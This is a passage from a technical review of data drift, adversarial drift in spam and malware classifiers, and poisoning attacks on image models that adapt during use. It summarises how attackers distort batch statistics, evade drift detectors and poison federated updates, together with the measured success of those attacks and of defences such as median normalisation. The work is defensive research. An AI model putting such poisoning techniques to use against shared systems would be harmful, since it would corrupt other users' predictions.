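Detectors that watch the inputs avoid this delay. One common type compares two windows of data:

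1. Keep a reference window of older inputs and a second window of recent ones.
2. Compute a summary of each, such as the average brightness of the images.
3. Test whether a difference this large could plausibly arise if both windows came from the same distribution.
4. If not, raise an alarm.

Take two windows of 1,000 images, each from a separate trip. Brightness varies with a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a new camera raises its average from 120 to 126. The difference divided by its standard error is

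$$z = \frac{126-120}{20\sqrt{1/1000+1/1000}} \approx 6.7$$

Chance alone would produce a difference like this less than once in a billion comparisons, so the detector raises an alarm. The inputs have changed, but if the classifier recognises pedestrians by their shape, a difference of six brightness levels may not affect any predictions or reduce accuracy.

Correlated frames can cause false alarms. If each window contains 20 scenes with 50 nearly identical frames each, it holds only about 20 independent measurements. The standard error is then 6.3, so a difference of six levels is ordinary. A test that counts all 1,000 frames as independent would give $z = 6.7$ for that difference.

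Gunasekara and colleagues use "virtual drift" for changes that don't affect the decision boundary, and say these changes don't affect the model. That is true of the brighter camera but not of fog, which causes errors without changing any correct label. An input detector can't distinguish these two cases. It can also miss a change in the labels, and an opponent can design inputs to evade it.

Some newer methods adapt when they detect a shift. Maharana and colleagues describe on-demand adaptation, which saves computation by updating the model only after a significant shift. Swinnen and Tuytelaars suggest the same for their adapters, which currently update on a fixed schedule. Besides wasting an operator's time, a false alarm in such a system starts an update that may not be needed.

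### Gradual or abrupt

The evidence for gradual change is strongest over short periods within a single recording. The campus walk moves from one environment to the next through intermediate views, and neighbouring frames are so similar that occasional small updates can keep a model adapted.

The evidence that data drift gradually is weaker over periods of years. Yao and colleagues accepted a dataset only if accuracy fell substantially and gradually. They left out the drug data because the drop was sudden, and the rainfall data because there was no clear drop. Datasets chosen by this rule can't show how common gradual drift is. Schirmer and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both define their problem to include a limit on the change between steps, so the limit is an assumption of their methods and not a finding.

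Accuracy can also fall gradually without the kind of gradual change that the theory of self-training requires. A new subject's share of the headlines grows over time, but each headline about it is new from the start, as in the stream that gains 1% of dense-fog images a day. Self-training may therefore fail from the first step.

A budget for total change fits these measurements better than a limit on every step, because it allows for years when NumPy changes little, slow changes in land use, and a sudden break like the one in the drug data. But the algorithms with guarantees under such a budget need feedback on their errors, and most deployed image models get none. Operators often do know when a camera was replaced or a coding system changed, and they could signal such jumps to the model.

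## How drift caused by an opponent differs

When an opponent causes the drift, the next input distribution depends on the deployed model. For example, a spammer who discovers that a filter blocks the word "free" stops using that word. Most of the evidence on this dependence comes from spam and malicious software, where people have had reasons to outwit classifiers for more than twenty years.

### The repeated game

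Let $P^-$ be the distribution of legitimate inputs, $P^+$ the distribution of malicious inputs as the opponent would write them if there were no classifier, and $\pi$ the malicious share. Each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The defender deploys a classifier with weights $\theta_t$.
2. The opponent gathers information $I_t$ about it, for example by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through.
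3. The opponent chooses a rule $A_t$ that turns each malicious input $x$ into an altered version $A_t(x)$.
4. The defender receives the mixture of legitimate and altered inputs, and may update the classifier.

The opponent's choice is

$$A_t \in \arg\max_A\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^+}\big[u(\theta_t, A(x)) - W(x, A(x)) \,\big|\, I_t\big]$$

and the next distribution is

$$P_{t+1} = (1-\pi)\,P^- + \pi\,A_t(P^+)$$

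where $A_t(P^+)$ is the distribution of the altered inputs. The opponent's knowledge is $I_t$, which can range from the full weights to the answers to a few test messages. The cost $W$ sets the budget, and it is infinite for changes that defeat the purpose of the input, since a spam message that no longer advertises anything is worthless. The function $u$ expresses the aim. It may reward every error the classifier makes, or only getting one fake invoice past one company's filter.

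### A spammer who knows the filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed a game of this kind. They argued that methods for concept drift don't solve the problem, because those methods let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier.

Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier. Each word $w$ adds $\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legitimate})}$ to a message's score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. A spammer who knows these numbers finds the lowest-cost changes that bring the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose a message is 3 points over, each innocent-looking word removes half a point at a cost of 1, and delivery is worth 20. The spammer adds six words. A message 12 points over would need 24 words, so the spammer doesn't change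 it. Messages that already get through are also left unchanged. The changes are therefore concentrated on blocked messages that can reach the threshold at low cost, and they use the words on which the filter relies too heavily.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated such a spammer on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed:

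| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers add words to their messages, the ordinary filter catches no spam. Its accuracy only falls from 96.7% to 83.3%, because it still correctly classifies the legitimate mail, which is most of the total. If spam were 1% of the mail, a filter could miss all of it and still be 99% accurate.

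The improved filter works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it has received, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. A message full of suspicious words is more likely to be innocent if any sensible spammer would have disguised it. But this filter needs to know the spammer's costs and gains, and the simulated spammer acts as if the filter were still the ordinary one.

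When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so the retrained filter no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and after another round of training the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again. In every round, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's next move did better than a plain one trained on the previous round's mail.

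Even a large amount of past data is a poor guide to an opponent's next change. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio (2024) argues that previously collected data can't properly represent evasion and poisoning, so developers have to test their systems by simulating attacks against them. A recorded stream contains an opponent's responses to older classifiers, and replaying it doesn't show how the opponent would respond to a new one.

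### From full knowledge to probing

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that the opponent knows the classifier perfectly. They studied how an opponent could learn enough about it to mount an attack, and found efficient methods for linear classifiers. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, returned to the exchange in which the opponent adapts to the current classifier and the defender then updates it.

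*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) connected this work with the study of drift. Baqazi's slides of the same title use "adversarial drift" to cover both changes designed to evade the classifier immediately and changes that make later evasion easier. An opponent may therefore accept a loss in one round to gain in another. The slides also describe an experiment that split malware into two periods of 60,000 samples each. Its lesson was that tests should follow the order in which samples appeared. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the periods at random, so the classifier trains on samples that appeared after some of those it is tested on.

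Sethi and Kantardzic take up another idea from the 2013 paper, data nullification. An opponent who has learned enough about the training data can make malicious inputs that match legitimate ones on every feature. Retraining on the same features then can't help, because they no longer separate the two classes.

### A model the opponent cannot probe

Suppose legitimate inputs have the features (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the classifier checks both features, an opponent who probes it will learn to send (1, 1), which the defender can't distinguish from a legitimate input. If it checks only the first, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) get through, so probing can't reveal that the second feature matters. The defender can then recognize attacks that use (1, 0), because legitimate inputs have (1, 1). This classifier is easier to evade, but the defender is more likely to notice the attack and recover.

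The detector that Sethi and Kantardzic built on this idea works as follows:

1. Rank the features by how informative they are and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train a visible model on one set and a hidden model on the other. Only the visible model's decisions leave the system.
3. Keep a running average of how often the two models disagree.
4. If it moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, obtain labels for a batch of inputs.
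5. If accuracy on the batch has dropped significantly, retrain both models and deal the features again.

They tested it against a simulated opponent that probes the visible model, trains its own models on the answers, discards any attack it is unsure about, and sends the rest. Each stream had 100,000 inputs, half of them malicious, and five cycles of attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column is for an earlier detector by the same researchers, which watches for a rise in the number of uncertain predictions:

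| Stream | Frozen model | Uncertainty detector | Hidden-model detector | All labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 55.1 | 54.9 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 54.8 | 54.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Phishing websites | 50.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 52.9 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 |

The first attack began after 10,000 inputs. A model that was perfect until then and missed every malicious input afterwards would score $10 + 90/2 = 55\%$, so the frozen model's scores mean that it caught almost none of the attacks. The hidden-model detector found all five attacks in every stream and used labels for 5% of the inputs. The uncertainty detector found none in the first two streams and two in each of the others, because the opponent had kept only attacks that the visible model would accept with confidence. (Methods such as EATA, which learn most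 from confident predictions, would trust these inputs too.)

These are good results against this opponent. However, the simulator always drew legitimate inputs from the original data, so they never drifted. The experiment shows that the detector can find attacks in an otherwise stable stream, but not whether it can distinguish attacks from natural drift. The opponent also knew nothing about the hidden model. Splitting the features again after each attack exposes some that were hidden, and Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an opponent could combine what it learns over several cycles. Keeping the same split avoids this, but it lowered accuracy by about two points on average.

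### What malware from several years can show

Data streams from real security systems drift. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) reports that spam classifiers tend to perform worse as spammers change tactics. But we can't tell from a falling score how much of the drift was a response to the classifier.

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) investigated why malware detection declines over time, using labelled Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months of apps and compared it each month with two classifiers also trained on some of that month's apps. One of the two added both malicious and harmless apps, and the other added only malicious ones. These two performed about equally well, so changes in harmless apps explained little of the decline. Most of it came from the rise of two malware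 families, Airpush and Dnotua. Adding later Dnotua samples to the training data improved detection considerably.

This fits the idea that adversarial drift changes only the malicious class. It doesn't show that malware authors were responding to a classifier, since a malware family can also spread because it makes money. They may have been evading the detectors of their day, but they could not have been responding to the classifier that Chow and colleagues trained years later.

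*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) separates evasion from ordinary change by adding the evasion itself. The study divides more than a decade of Android apps into yearly slices and tests classifiers in three ways: on apps from the year of training, on apps from other years without updates, and after retraining on all the data so far. It also applies adversarial perturbations, changes computed to mislead a classifier. If $a(s,t)$ is accuracy on unaltered apps from year $t$ after training on year $s$, and $\tilde a(s,t)$ is accuracy on altered ones, this design allows two separate comparisons:

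$$\text{loss from drift} = a(t,t) - a(s,t), \qquad \text{loss from evasion} = a(s,t) - \tilde a(s,t)$$

The retraining test can then show whether updates that repair the first loss also repair the second. The separation is clean only for the evasion the researchers added, because the unaltered malware already contains whatever its writers did to avoid earlier detectors. The first difference therefore mixes ordinary software change with past evasion by real opponents.

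### "Adversarial" without an enemy

In online learning, an adversary is used to prove guarantees that hold in the worst case. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance. Weather can be modeled this way because it doesn't react to the learner, even if the losses it causes are as high as possible. An adaptive adversary chooses each loss after seeing the learner's earlier choices, as a spammer can.

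Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed choice on the same sequence. This is misleading against an adaptive adversary, because a different choice would have produced a different sequence. Suppose spammers send a lot of mail the day after a lenient filter and little the day after a strict one. The daily costs, including legitimate mail that the filter blocks, are:

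| Today's filter | After a lenient day | After a strict day |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On any given day's mail, the lenient filter's loss is 0.1 lower than the strict filter's. A provider that always uses the lenient filter has a loss of 0.5 a day and no regret, since the strict filter's loss on the same mail would have been 0.6. But if the provider had always used the strict filter, its loss would have been only 0.2 a day after the first day, because much less spam would have arrived.

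Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret to correct this. If $c_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the cost at time $t$ after the choices $a_1,\dots,a_t$, policy regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T c_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^T c_t(a,\dots,a)$$

The second sum also lets the adversary respond to the alternative. If the adversary's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the adversary could punish one bad first choice forever. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for a block of rounds, so that most of the block reflects the adversary's response to that choice. An algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt T$ then achieves policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The guarantees of Besbes and colleagues for a limited budget of change use the ordinary comparison, so they don't measure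 how the adversary would have responded to different choices.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) uses "adversarial" in yet another sense. Its "drift adversarials" are streams whose drift a detector misses, whether or not anyone designed them. Suppose a detector compares the last 24 hours of road images with the 24 hours before. The share of night images rises and falls every day, but both windows always contain the same mixture, so the detector finds no change. Hinder and colleagues prove that, without sampling error, a detector with two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ misses exactly the changes that repeat with period $l$.

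In simulations with windows of 100 samples, the sliding detector raised no alarm on a stream that repeated every 100 samples, because its smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs. A detector whose reference window kept growing found the drift easily. Ignoring changes that repeat at the window length can be useful. In pressure data from a water network, one-day windows detected the difference between weekdays and weekends, while one-week windows ignored that cycle and mainly detected a leak. But an opponent who knew the window length could time an attack to match it.

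### Whether the inputs reveal the cause

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that reacts to real drift and ignores poisoned data. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs, and works on labelled batches:

1. Train the network to reconstruct recent inputs and their labels.
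2. Measure the reconstruction error on each new batch and estimate its trend.
3. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one, and signal drift if it doesn't.

Two safeguards limit the influence of poisoned data. One gives extreme examples less weight in training, and the other switches off input features that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five existing ones on twelve streams, six artificial and six real. One attack gave 5–25% of the examples a random wrong label. The other inserted 10–100 false concepts, each a coherent group of 250 artificial examples. The new detector had the best robustness score on every stream, averaging 0.82 for wrong labels and 0.75 for false concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best-ranked existing detector. The paper defines this score as a relative loss of performance, so lower values should be better,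 but its tables treat higher values as better. The ranking is still credible because the accuracy curves agree with it. With 25% wrong labels, the classifier paired with the new detector showed no sharp decline, while the others were often close to guessing in accuracy. Without its two safeguards, the new detector was only slightly better than the existing ones.

However, the method separates changes by their size and pattern, which are only clues to their cause. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes increasingly common, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the stream. Under this assumption, a new kind of vehicle could look like poison while it is still rare, and an opponent's false examples could look like real drift if their number grows slowly. The experiments also used random poison, whereas a real opponent would aim it at the detector.

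No method that sees only the inputs can solve the problem completely. Suppose that fog would naturally move a stream to the distribution $Q$, and that an opponent instead uploads real photographs of fog, also drawn from $Q$. For any detector $d$ that examines $n$ inputs,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{weather}}\big(d(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\text{alarm}\big) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{opponent}}\big(d(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\text{alarm}\big)$$

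because the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. A detector that catches 90% of these attacks also raises an alarm in 90% of cases of natural fog, and collecting more images doesn't help. In practice, the imitation may be imperfect. Malware still has to do its damage, for example, and this may leave traces in features that its author can't change. More data can then expose the difference, provided the detector examines those features.

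Evidence from outside the inputs can help more. A weather station can confirm that there was fog. Account records can show that one user sent hundreds of slight variations of the same message. Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated opponent probes a classifier this way. They mixed these probes into the stream at a rate of only 5%, and accuracy hardly changed until the attack began, so a detector that watched the error rate would probably have missed them. Experts can also take apart a suspicious program and look for code that serves only to mislead a classifier.

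The most direct test is to vary the model. A provider could randomly assign users to one of two filters and compare the mail each group receives. Natural drift should affect both groups alike, while spammers who adapt to the filter they face will make the groups diverge. The hidden model allows a similar test within a single system, since natural drift should not favour the features that the defender happened to make visible. Either test can miss an opponent who uses one attack against everything. Honest applicants who change their behaviour after a decision would also produce a difference between the groups, so a difference shows only that people are responding to the model.

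## Poisoned inputs and the models that learn from them

A frozen model's prediction for an input depends only on that input. An attacker can alter an image so that the model gets it wrong, which is called evasion, but this doesn't change the predictions other people get. An adapting model uses each batch to set its normalisation statistics or update its weights, so one user's input can change the prediction for another's. Poisoning attacks exploit this to cause errors on inputs the attacker never altered.

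Take one channel of a batch-normalisation layer and a batch of 20 images. Nineteen images have activations that average 0, and the twentieth has an activation of 40. The batch mean is $40/20 = 2$, so the layer subtracts 2 from all twenty. The outlier also inflates the spread. If the nineteen have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the whole batch is

$$\sqrt{\frac{19\,(1+2^2) + 38^2}{20}} \approx 8.8$$

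An ordinary image with an activation of 1 should come out as about +1, but instead comes out as $(1-2)/8.8$, or about −0.11.

A traffic jam distorts the statistics in a similar way by accident, but an attacker can search for the most harmful inputs. If the model recomputes its statistics for every batch, the distortion lasts for only one batch, whereas a bad gradient step stays in the weights and affects later batches.

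A road classifier's exposure to poisoned inputs depends on whether cars share it. If each car adapts its own model, an attacker has to put something in front of that car's camera. When a fleet sends its images to a server that adapts one model on mixed batches, a single compromised car can cause errors in all the others.

### What attackers have achieved

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who knows the model's weights just before each batch and can read the other inputs in it, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. The attacker tries to make the model give one unaltered image a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C, with 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 (5%), the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in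 only 23% to 26% of trials with 5% malicious images, and the attacker needed to control 20% of the batch to reach 83% to 93%.

In these trials, the malicious images could look like anything. When Wu and colleagues allowed only almost invisible changes, the attack needed 32 malicious images per batch instead of 16 to succeed almost always on ImageNet-C. An attacker could also target all the other images in the batch at once. For a model that only re-estimates its statistics, making 10% of the batch malicious raised the error on the other ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

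Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, considered such an attacker unrealistic. A cloud service doesn't show its users each other's images, and its weights change with every update. Their attacker knows only the architecture and the starting weights, as with a public model, and sees the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. The attack also has to take place while the service is running. The table gives the error on other users' images, in per cent, with the malicious inputs spread evenly through the stream. It shows the most harmful of the earlier attacks and the more harmful of two new ones that Su and colleagues designed for these limits. (ROID, like CoTTA, averages its weights over time.)

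| Test set | Method | No attack | Earlier attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (frozen model 43.8) | Tent | 19.7 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| | EATA | 18.0 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| | SAR | 18.9 | 19.9 | 26.8 |
| | CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| | ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet-C (frozen model 82.1) | Tent | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| | SAR | 61.3 | 64.9 | 72.6 |
| | CoTTA | 63.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
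| | ROID | 53.4 | 59.9 | 57.7 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. This fits CoTTA and ROID, although CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C rose by 10 points when the malicious inputs came in bursts. It fits Tent and EATA less well, because the new attacks pushed their error on CIFAR-10-C above the frozen model's. On ImageNet-C, though, every method under attack still had lower error than the frozen model.

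On CIFAR-100-C, Tent does worse than the frozen model even without an attack. Two of the earlier attacks lowered its error instead of raising it, from 60.3% to 33.9% with one and 42.4% with the other.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants only images with a chosen mark, such as a patch in the corners or a faint wave pattern, to receive a particular wrong label. On a road sign, the mark might be a sticker. The attacker knows the starting weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. With the wave pattern on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on 90% to 96% of marked images across five adaptation methods. Without the attack, about 3% of marked images received that label.

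An operator without labels can't measure accuracy but can track how often the model predicts each class. The attack hardly changed these frequencies, which diverged from normal by 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 under an earlier attack that affects whole classes. Two other checks detected larger changes. One measures the shift in the uncertainty of predictions, and the other measures the change in how often predictions flip when an image is slightly altered. Zero means no change on both. The attack scored 0.225 and 20.2, close to the 0.245 and 20.1 for a version not designed to avoid detection. The attack is therefore hard to detect from class frequencies alone, but the other two checks might reveal it.

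### Why estimates of the risk differ

Studies with less-informed attackers let them submit a larger share of the inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen let the attacker submit as many inputs as all the other users together, a ratio they took from Su and colleagues. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the attack's success rate averaged about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the rate fell to about 38%. A busy service might receive 1% of its inputs from one attacker, and these results give little reason to expect a reliable attack at that level. In Wu and colleagues' study, however, an insider who could see the whole batch needed only 2.5% of it to succeed in 58% to 81% of trials on ImageNet-C.

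Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who has no knowledge of the deployed model and prepares the attack on a substitute trained on similar labelled data. Altering every image in the stream lowered Tent's average accuracy from 85.4% to 27.8% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy was measured on the altered images themselves, so this figure mixes evasion with poisoning. The frozen model fell from 80.1% to 37.6% on the same images, so evasion alone could account for most of the drop.

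| Study | What the attacker knows | Sees others' inputs | Attacker's share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Yes | 5% | 93–99% success on ImageNet-C |
| Su and colleagues | Starting weights, answers to own inputs | No | Half | CIFAR-10-C error up to 73.9% for Tent, 18.3% for CoTTA |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Starting weights | No | Half | 90–96% success on CIFAR-10-C |
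| Koziak and Guo | Similar labelled data | No | All | Tent's accuracy falls to 27.8% on PACS |

Keeping a service's current weights secret gives it only limited protection. Su and colleagues ran the same attack on EATA with three levels of attacker knowledge. The error rose to 23.3% when the attacker had only the starting weights, 45.2% when the attacker also learned from the service's answers, and 52.3% when the attacker had the current weights. The service's answers were full lists of class probabilities. A service that returned only the predicted class would reveal less, as would one whose starting weights were never public.

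These attacks also depend on inputs sharing a batch. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack needs the attacker's inputs and the marked image to arrive in the same batch, which is easier to arrange on a quiet service than on a busy one. Wu and colleagues left out methods that adapt to each input separately because these avoid the problem altogether. They add that such methods usually perform worse than batch-based ones.

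### Robust statistics

The most direct fix is to use statistics that one extreme value can't move far. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean any distance, while the median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as fewer than half the values in the batch are malicious. In the example with twenty activations, the median stays near 0 if the nineteen ordinary values are evenly spread around it.

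Poisoned inputs can still distort the spread, because the method still averages the squared distances, now measured from the median. An activation of 1 then becomes about +0.11, which has the right sign but is still far too small. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy a lot, so they left it out.

They tested the method against an attacker who knew the model, the defence and even the correct labels in the batch. For a model that only re-estimates its statistics, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C, where 20% of the images were malicious, and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C, where 10% were. With no attack, the median raised the error by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C.

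The same paper includes a test on road scenes. A network trained on Cityscapes adapted to computer-generated street images in batches of three, one of them malicious. Attempts to change the label of one pixel in another image succeeded 69.2% of the time when the network used ordinary statistics and never when it used the median. Without an attack, using the median lowered the network's mIoU from 25.4 to 24.2.

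Nguyen and Nguyen found much weaker protection: the median reduced the success rate of their attack on Tent only from 89.6% to 78.0%. Their attacker supplies half of the batch, the point at which the theorem stops applying. They also argue that the median mainly makes it hard for an attacker to work out how to improve an input, and that an attack prepared on ordinary batch normalisation still transfers. If so, the earlier tests overstated the protection. When Koziak and Guo altered every image, the median didn't help, because all the values it chose from were already wrong.

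Wu and colleagues instead mixed the batch statistics with those from training, which no user can alter. With a weight of 60% on the training statistics, the batch mean of 2 in the example becomes 0.8. They also used only training statistics in some of the last layers, where the attack had the most effect. Together these measures cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about half when 10% of the images were malicious, and lowered accuracy by only about two points. However, the mixing also removes 60% of the correction that a foggy batch would have made to the mean.

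### Filters, teachers and restored weights

Confidence thresholds protect a model only when attackers don't account for them. In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images tended to produce confident predictions. These images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. EATA and SAR filter out uncertain inputs, but on CIFAR-10-C, Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded against them at least as often as against Tent.

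Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C, where the error without an attack is 19.7%. They used two kinds of malicious input, one that the model classifies confidently and one that leaves it uncertain:

| Defences | Error with confident inputs (%) | Error with uncertain inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Confidence threshold | 46.2 | 35.9 |
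| Threshold and agreement between altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| The same, with an averaged teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| The same, with restoration of source weights | 20.4 | 20.3 |

Restoration alone reduced the errors to 29.7% and 50.7%, but it gave no further improvement when added to the other defences. The combined defences brought the error almost back to its level without an attack.

CoTTA's resistance to poisoning may not last. Its averaged teacher only delays a consistent error, by about a thousand updates, and CIFAR-10-C takes only 750, so an attacker might do better on a longer stream. Even on a short stream, a simple change to the attacker's images raised the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack against CoTTA from about 13% to 41%.

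Koziak and Guo's defence, SAFER, also averages predictions over altered copies. It makes four altered copies of each image, drops whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, and averages the rest. On PACS, with every image attacked, it raised Tent's accuracy from 27.8% to 79.8%. Much of this gain comes from blurring away the attacker's fine changes, since JPEG compression alone reached 75.8%. Without an attack, SAFER lowered accuracy by less than a point on average on PACS, but by about five points on some parts of OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. The network also has to process five images instead of one. Koziak and Guo report that an attacker who knows about the defence and plans for it defeats it.

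Of these defences, training the source model on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean images the most. In the same study, a frozen model trained this way scored about 58% with or without an attack, 22 points below the ordinary frozen model's score on clean images. The training also protects adapting models only partially. Wu and colleagues still succeeded in more than 70% of trials against adapting models trained this way on ImageNet-C, using 16% of the batch.

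### Separating users

Giving each user a separate copy of the model prevents one user's inputs from affecting another user's model. However, each copy then has less data to learn from, and it can take thousands of images before gradient steps help.

A common way to recover the lost data opens the channel again. In federated learning, users keep their data and send only weight updates, which a server averages into a shared model. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, study this arrangement for models that adapt during use. If client $i$ contributes an update $\Delta\theta_i$ based on $n_i$ inputs, the shared weights change by

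$$\eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size. With ten clients of equal size and $\eta = 1$, a tenth of a malicious client's update reaches everyone in each round. The attacker sees only the shared model, not the other clients' data or updates, and keeps each update small enough to look normal. Iftee and colleagues report that the damage spreads to honest clients and considerably lowers their accuracy.

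Several of these defences began as protection against accidental errors, so they also affect a model that nobody attacks:

| Defence | Helps under natural drift when | Slows or limits adaptation when |
|---|---|---|
| Median statistics | A batch contains a few odd images | A minority of the batch carries the real change |
| Mixing in training statistics | Batches are small or skewed | The inputs have changed a lot |
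| Confidence threshold | Doubtful pseudo-labels are mostly wrong | Conditions are so new that most predictions are uncertain |
| Averaged teacher | Errors are brief and random | The change is sudden |
| Restoring source weights | The stream is long | The change is permanent, as with a new camera |
| Separating users | Users face different conditions | Each user has few images |

### How often an opponent can attack

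None of these experiments shows whether a defence can work indefinitely. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine this for supervised learning, where labelled tasks arrive one after another. They describe a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In each round, the defender chooses how strongly to hold the model near its previous weights, by setting the matrix $H_t$ in

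$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\ \Big\{L_t(w) + \tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big\}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the current task. The opponent knows the model and the data, and may alter the data of some tasks to raise the model's error over all tasks so far. What the defender can guarantee depends on how many of the $T$ tasks the opponent may alter, how large each change may be, and whether the changes push in a consistent direction or average to zero. A change counts as bounded here if its permitted squared size grows more slowly than $T$.

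| Tasks attacked | Size of each change | Direction | Does the excess error fall to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Consistent | No guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with detection |
| A constant share | Bounded | Averages to zero | Yes |

A simple average shows why the frequency of poisoning matters. Suppose the model estimates one number by averaging the labels of $T$ tasks. If an opponent raises the labels by $b$ in a share $q$ of the tasks, the estimate is wrong by $qb$ however long training continues. If the opponent can alter only $K$ tasks in total, the estimate is wrong by $Kb/T$, which shrinks as $T$ grows unless $b$ grows just as fast.

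Detection stops $b$ from growing that fast. Hu and Duan's method compares the last two weight updates and discards both if the jump is too large. To keep the chance of ever discarding honest tasks below $\epsilon$, it has to tolerate changes of order $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$. The opponent can therefore shift the average by about $K\sqrt{T/\epsilon}/T$ without triggering an alarm, and squaring this gives the rate in their theorem:

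$$\text{excess error} = O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}\right)$$

Doubling the number of attacks quadruples the number of tasks needed to make their effect negligible. The number of attacks may also grow over time if the random noise in the labels is well behaved, but the share of tasks attacked must still shrink towards zero.

In an experiment with 100 image-classification tasks, ten of them poisoned, the detector found every attack, and accuracy stayed close to its level without attacks. A method that replays stored examples performed better under these occasional attacks than one that only penalises changes to important weights, but worse under frequent attacks.

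The convergence theorem assumes linear regression with one fixed set of correct weights, which excludes concept shift, and an opponent who alters only labels. It does allow the inputs to drift. The detector also relies on honest tasks resembling each other. A car entering a tunnel could cause a jump as large as one caused by an attack, and the method would then discard the updates the car needed.

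The result applies even less directly to a model that adapts without labels. The theory can assume that most tasks are clean when labels are available, but a model that trains on its own predictions may not meet that condition even without an adversary.

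## Changes that unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

No method that uses only inputs can detect or adapt to a change that leaves those inputs unchanged. Suppose a road classifier also has to judge whether cars may use a lane, and a city opens its tram lanes to cars overnight without repainting them. The images look the same, but the correct label for a tram lane has changed from "closed" to "open".

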